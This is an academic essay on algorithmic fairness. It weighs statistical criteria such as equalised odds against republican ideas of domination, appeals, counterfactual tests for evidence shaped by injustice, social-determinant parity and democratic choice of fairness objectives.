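In the republican tradition of political thought (unrelated to the American party), living at someone else's mercy is a loss of freedom, even for people with homes, jobs and votes. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, quotes the definition by Philip Pettit, a leading modern republican. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, "with impunity and at will", in choices the other is in a position to make. By this definition, a defendant with a kind judge, a slave with a kind master and a wife who flatters a bad-tempered husband to keep the peace are all dominated. Interference is not always domination. For example, an alcoholic may be grateful to a friend who locks the drinks cupboard.

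Suppose two benefits offices use the same model to stop payments they suspect are mistaken. Each office has 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are entitled to their money, and the model wrongly flags 10% of each group. It also misses equal shares of the women and men who are not entitled, so it satisfies equalised odds. In the first office, officials give no reasons, nobody can appeal, and the director can change the threshold at any time. In the second, claimants receive an explanation and can appeal to an independent tribunal. Men appeal more often than women there.

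| | No appeals | Appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Women whose payments the office wrongly stops | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Men whose payments the office wrongly stops | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Women who win their money back | 0 | 40 |
| Men who win their money back | 0 | 80 |
| Final error rate, women | 10% | 6% |
| Final error rate, men | 10% | 2% |

An auditor who compared final error rates would pass the first office and fail the second, even though the second leaves fewer women and fewer men without money they are owed and has less unchecked power over all of them. The gap between women and men at the second office is a good reason to help women appeal. Abolishing appeals would also close the gap, but it would leave both women and men worse off.

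An explanation shows a claimant what to dispute, such as a record that wrongly lists a second address. An appeal puts the dispute before someone who can reverse the decision. Claimants can go further and contest the rule itself, for instance by asking why a second address should count against anyone. These protections help even people who never use them, because an office that may have to defend any of its decisions has a reason to make all of them carefully.

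Pettit suggests reducing domination by protecting the powerless, regulating how the powerful use their resources, or giving the powerless new resources. A parity requirement that claimants could enforce in court would be a modest form of regulation. If the director adopted parity voluntarily and could drop it at will, it would be closer to the kind master's restraint.

Narayanan reports that campaigners have found it much harder to secure meaningful appeals and explanations than to get statistical disparities fixed. Appeals need staff, and institutions often automate decisions to save on staff. He and a co-author have repeatedly seen vendors sell tools on the promise of full automation and then, when errors occur, point to fine print requiring a human to make the final decision.

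Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that rule by algorithm can reduce domination. As Hamilton summarises their argument, an algorithm cannot dominate anyone because it has no will of its own. It also removes officials' discretion in applying the law and stops hunger, pride and mood from affecting their judgement.

The point about the will proves little, because the director of the benefits office has a will and the model carries it out. The point about discretion is stronger. If 60 caseworkers decide for themselves, each has some arbitrary power over claimants, and a court would have to examine them one by one, whereas claimants can find and challenge a single published rule that all the caseworkers apply. But discretion also leaves room for mercy. Narayanan notes that judges who override risk assessments often do so for moral reasons that the designers left out, such as the lower culpability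 of young defendants.

Sparks and Jayaram say their claim holds only if citizens have equal influence over the officials in charge and a way to contest decisions. Otherwise, the algorithm may "simply transmit the will of its creators". Hamilton therefore regards their view as complementary to the claim that algorithms already threaten republican liberty. Hamilton's evidence comes from advertising and social media. In one example, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted advertisements do not spoil the surprise. He is adapting to a power he cannot check. Hamilton admits that the stakes are low here, but argues that leaving such platforms is not much of a remedy, since they also influence politicians and laws. Courts and benefits offices are clearer cases, because the people they judge cannot leave.

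A defender of formal criteria can reply that equalised odds was never supposed to measure domination. The two offices show that it doesn't, since they differ greatly in unchecked power but the model has the same error rates in both. But equal error rates still have some value in an office without appeals. If such an office wrongly stopped payments to 20% of the women and 10% of the men, the women would have a further complaint besides the lack of appeals.

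### Whether an algorithm can be fair

Narayanan argues, more radically, that treating fairness as a statistical property of algorithms is a category error. His chapter appears in *Contemporary debates in the ethics of artificial intelligence* (Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli, 2026), a collection that pairs essays defending opposing views. He reasons that fairness in practice concerns what happens to people, which depends on an organisation, its officials and the society around it. An algorithm's statistics contain little information about any of these, so in his view only the whole decision system can be fair or unfair.

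He asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Courts would still have used it to help decide whether to jail people for what they might do, which arguably fails to respect them as responsible agents. Defendants would still have had trouble understanding or challenging their scores, and the tool might still have delayed deeper reforms.

Narayanan also gives examples from hiring. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance. Journalists found that one video-interview tool gave the same candidate a much higher score when they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. Other tools measure how long applicants wait before popping a virtual balloon. Such a tool could select equal shares of every group and still demean applicants by making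 them perform for a machine. Employers use these tools mainly for lower-paid work, such as shop and call-centre jobs. An audit of one tool cannot detect that inequality because it compares only people who take the test, which the software engineers who build these tools rarely have to do.

The examples are persuasive, but "category error" is too strong. Road safety depends on drivers, weather and speed limits, yet a mechanic can find that a car's brakes are unsafe without studying any of them. Similarly, an auditor can find that a tool marks down women's CVs without studying the employer. Narayanan's own partial successes include Amazon's decision to scrap a gender-biased CV screener. Hedden's coin predictor is a harder case for Narayanan, since it seems perfectly fair and there is no institution around it. Most of Narayanan's purposes require only the weaker claim that an algorithm can have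 good figures while the system that uses it treats people badly.

### Building context into the test

If parity leaves out history and context, perhaps a better test could include them. Hellman proposed one way to do this in 2023, arguing that relying on evidence that reflects an earlier injustice is troubling because it can compound the original wrong. If discrimination impoverished a neighbourhood and so raised its crime rate, police who respond with more stops and searches add a second harm to the first.

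*Evidence Without Injustice* objects that Hellman's principle is too broad. It compares a model that sends patrols wherever past records show the most crime with a network of evenly spaced cameras that helps police respond to crimes already reported. Both send more officers to minority neighbourhoods, where innocent residents then face more stops. A city could equalise the two systems' false positive rates by requiring stronger evidence from the predictive model. The principle would count against both systems, but the predictive model still seems worse.

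The paper's counterfactual test explains why. An auditor identifies the mechanism that makes the evidence informative and decides whether it is part of a structural injustice. If it is, the auditor asks whether the evidence would still be informative without that injustice. Camera footage passes the test because cameras would record culprits in any society, and records of theft at a busy railway station pass because crowds attract pickpockets anyway. Past crime in a poor district, however, predicts future crime partly because segregation and disinvestment concentrated poverty there.

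The test also separates two medical cases that look alike. A drug may work badly in patients with diabetes, some of whom have the disease because they could not get healthy food. The drug would work no better in patients with diabetes in a just society, so evidence of diabetes passes the test. Unstable housing may also predict that treatment will fail, because patients miss appointments or have nowhere to store medicine. That evidence fails the test, and the hospital should offer transport or housing support instead of withholding the drug. When evidence fails, there is therefore reason to use it to help people rather than to punish or exclude them.

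Formally, E is evidence for an outcome O if P(O | E) differs from P(O), and it passes the test if P*(O | E) also differs from P*(O), where P* gives the probabilities in a similar world without the injustice. The test ignores how much they differ. Suppose that being in a certain district raises a home's monthly chance of burglary from 1% to 5%, and would raise it only to 1.2% if the city had never been segregated. By this formula the evidence passes, though segregation accounts for 95% of the increase. *Evidence Without Injustice* elsewhere treats partial dependence on injustice as failure, but very little social evidence would pass by that standard. It would be more useful to report how much of the evidence's force would remain without the injustice.

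Somebody also has to choose P*. The paper replies to sceptics that reasonable confidence is enough, and some cases are easy. In a just society, eyewitnesses would still see suspects run away, and postcodes would probably be much less informative about credit. It is harder to know whether past offences would still predict future ones, because that depends on why they do so now and which of those causes are unjust.

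Tang, London and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, propose measuring the context directly. They use "social determinant" to mean a condition of a place or institution that society has largely shaped, such as pollution or school funding. A postcode does not count because, unlike the schools in it, it is not something people can improve.

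Comparisons by race and sex can miss disadvantage linked to where people live. In census data from California, African American women had a median income of $38,000 in the least deprived areas and $18,800 in the most deprived. In one American health system with a uniform screening guideline, white women in poor areas had their first breast cancer screening more than three years later, on average, than white women in rich areas. When Tang and colleagues simulated screening women in poor areas at the ages usual in rich ones, early detections rose from 1,367 to 1,461 per 10,000 women screened. The simulation does not establish what causes the delay.

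They also argue that correcting for group membership alone can create new injustice. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 college places. A poor region has 200 minority and 200 majority applicants, and a rich region has 100 minority and 500 majority applicants. The rich region has better schools, so its applicants are twice as likely to score above any high cut-off. The table shows the share of each group that gets in, first with one cut-off for everyone and then with 40 places reserved for minority applicants.

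| | One cut-off | 40 reserved places |
|---|---|---|
| Minority, poor region | 6.25% | 10% |
| Minority, rich region | 12.5% | 20% |
| Majority, poor region | 6.25% | 5% |
| Majority, rich region | 12.5% | 10% |

The quota helps minority applicants from the poor region, but it adds more percentage points for those from the rich region. It also leaves majority applicants from the poor region worse off, though they had the same schooling as their minority neighbours. Tang and colleagues prove that, surprisingly, a quota in their model becomes more likely to hold poor majority applicants to a stricter standard than rich minority applicants as the gap between the regions narrows. This seems to depend on each region having its own cut-off. With one cut-off per group, as in the table, majority applicants face the stricter standard however large the gap. The model also assumes that race makes no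 difference within a region, so it leaves out discrimination inside a school.

Tang and colleagues suggest auditing with "Social Determinant Parity", which compares outcomes across areas with different levels of deprivation. This changes only the group G in the formula used by the original criteria.

These proposals show that some formal tests can represent structural injustice. They also support a good deal of the critics' case, because each needs information beyond scores, outcomes and the usual groups. An auditor must decide which institutions are unjust before running the counterfactual test, and Lazar and Stone's principle requires a judgement about who is systematically disadvantaged. Measuring social determinants involves less moral judgement, but someone must still choose the conditions and draw the boundaries. A figure for school funding also records an effect of power without showing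 who sets the budget.

### Diagnosis and democratic decision

Narayanan and his co-authors Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt regard the original metrics as "at best diagnostics". They think an unequal error rate may be a sign that a decision system discriminates, but that designers should not treat equal error rates as a constraint to satisfy.

This fits both Smart Check, where equalising one figure made others worse, and the coin example, where unequal error rates had an innocent cause. But a diagnostic can miss serious problems. The benefits office without appeals would pass a test of equalised odds, so investigators who waited for a bad result would never examine it.

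A diagnosis also achieves little if nobody has to act on it. Employers in New York City, for example, can publish a poor impact ratio and change nothing. A constraint is cruder, but a rejected applicant can sue an employer for breaching it. The law could combine the two by requiring institutions to investigate and justify any large disparity, without requiring equality as the remedy. New York State's disparate impact rule comes close to this for employers.

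Lazar and Stone worried that engineers would bypass democracy when deciding how far to correct a disparity, and Narayanan shares the concern. He calls fairness research "a back door for values", because researchers can present political disputes about redistribution as technical problems. In 2016, Amazon used data on cost and efficiency to choose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery. Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in a neighbourhood that qualified. A designer could write a fairness criterion that permits this gap, halves it or forbids it. Narayanan considers Amazon's cost-based approach unjust, but he thinks the acceptable size of the gap should be decided through democratic politics, including public debate between elections.

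Somebody has already chosen the model's objective, so leaving the model alone would not make the process more democratic. Narayanan observes that algorithms for allocating donated organs have put utilitarian aims, such as saving the most lives, ahead of other values, apparently without much public debate. Green wants democratic control over whether to use an algorithm, as well as over which metric it should satisfy.

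Narayanan also warns that the public will strongly resist a criterion it finds unpalatable, however well philosophers defend it. He may be right, but it does not follow that a disparity is permissible whenever a majority accepts it. Defendants and benefit claimants are often unpopular, which is one reason to let them challenge in court even decisions that most voters support.

Voters and officials may not know how they rank competing values until they see concrete options. Narayanan draws here on Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators can discover how much they value freedom against security only by choosing between particular policies. But an algorithm needs an explicit objective from the start. Engineers could help by building several versions of a pretrial model and showing how many people would be jailed under each and how many offences each would fail to prevent. An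 elected body could then choose between them. Defendants would still need a way to challenge both that choice and the model's predictions about them.
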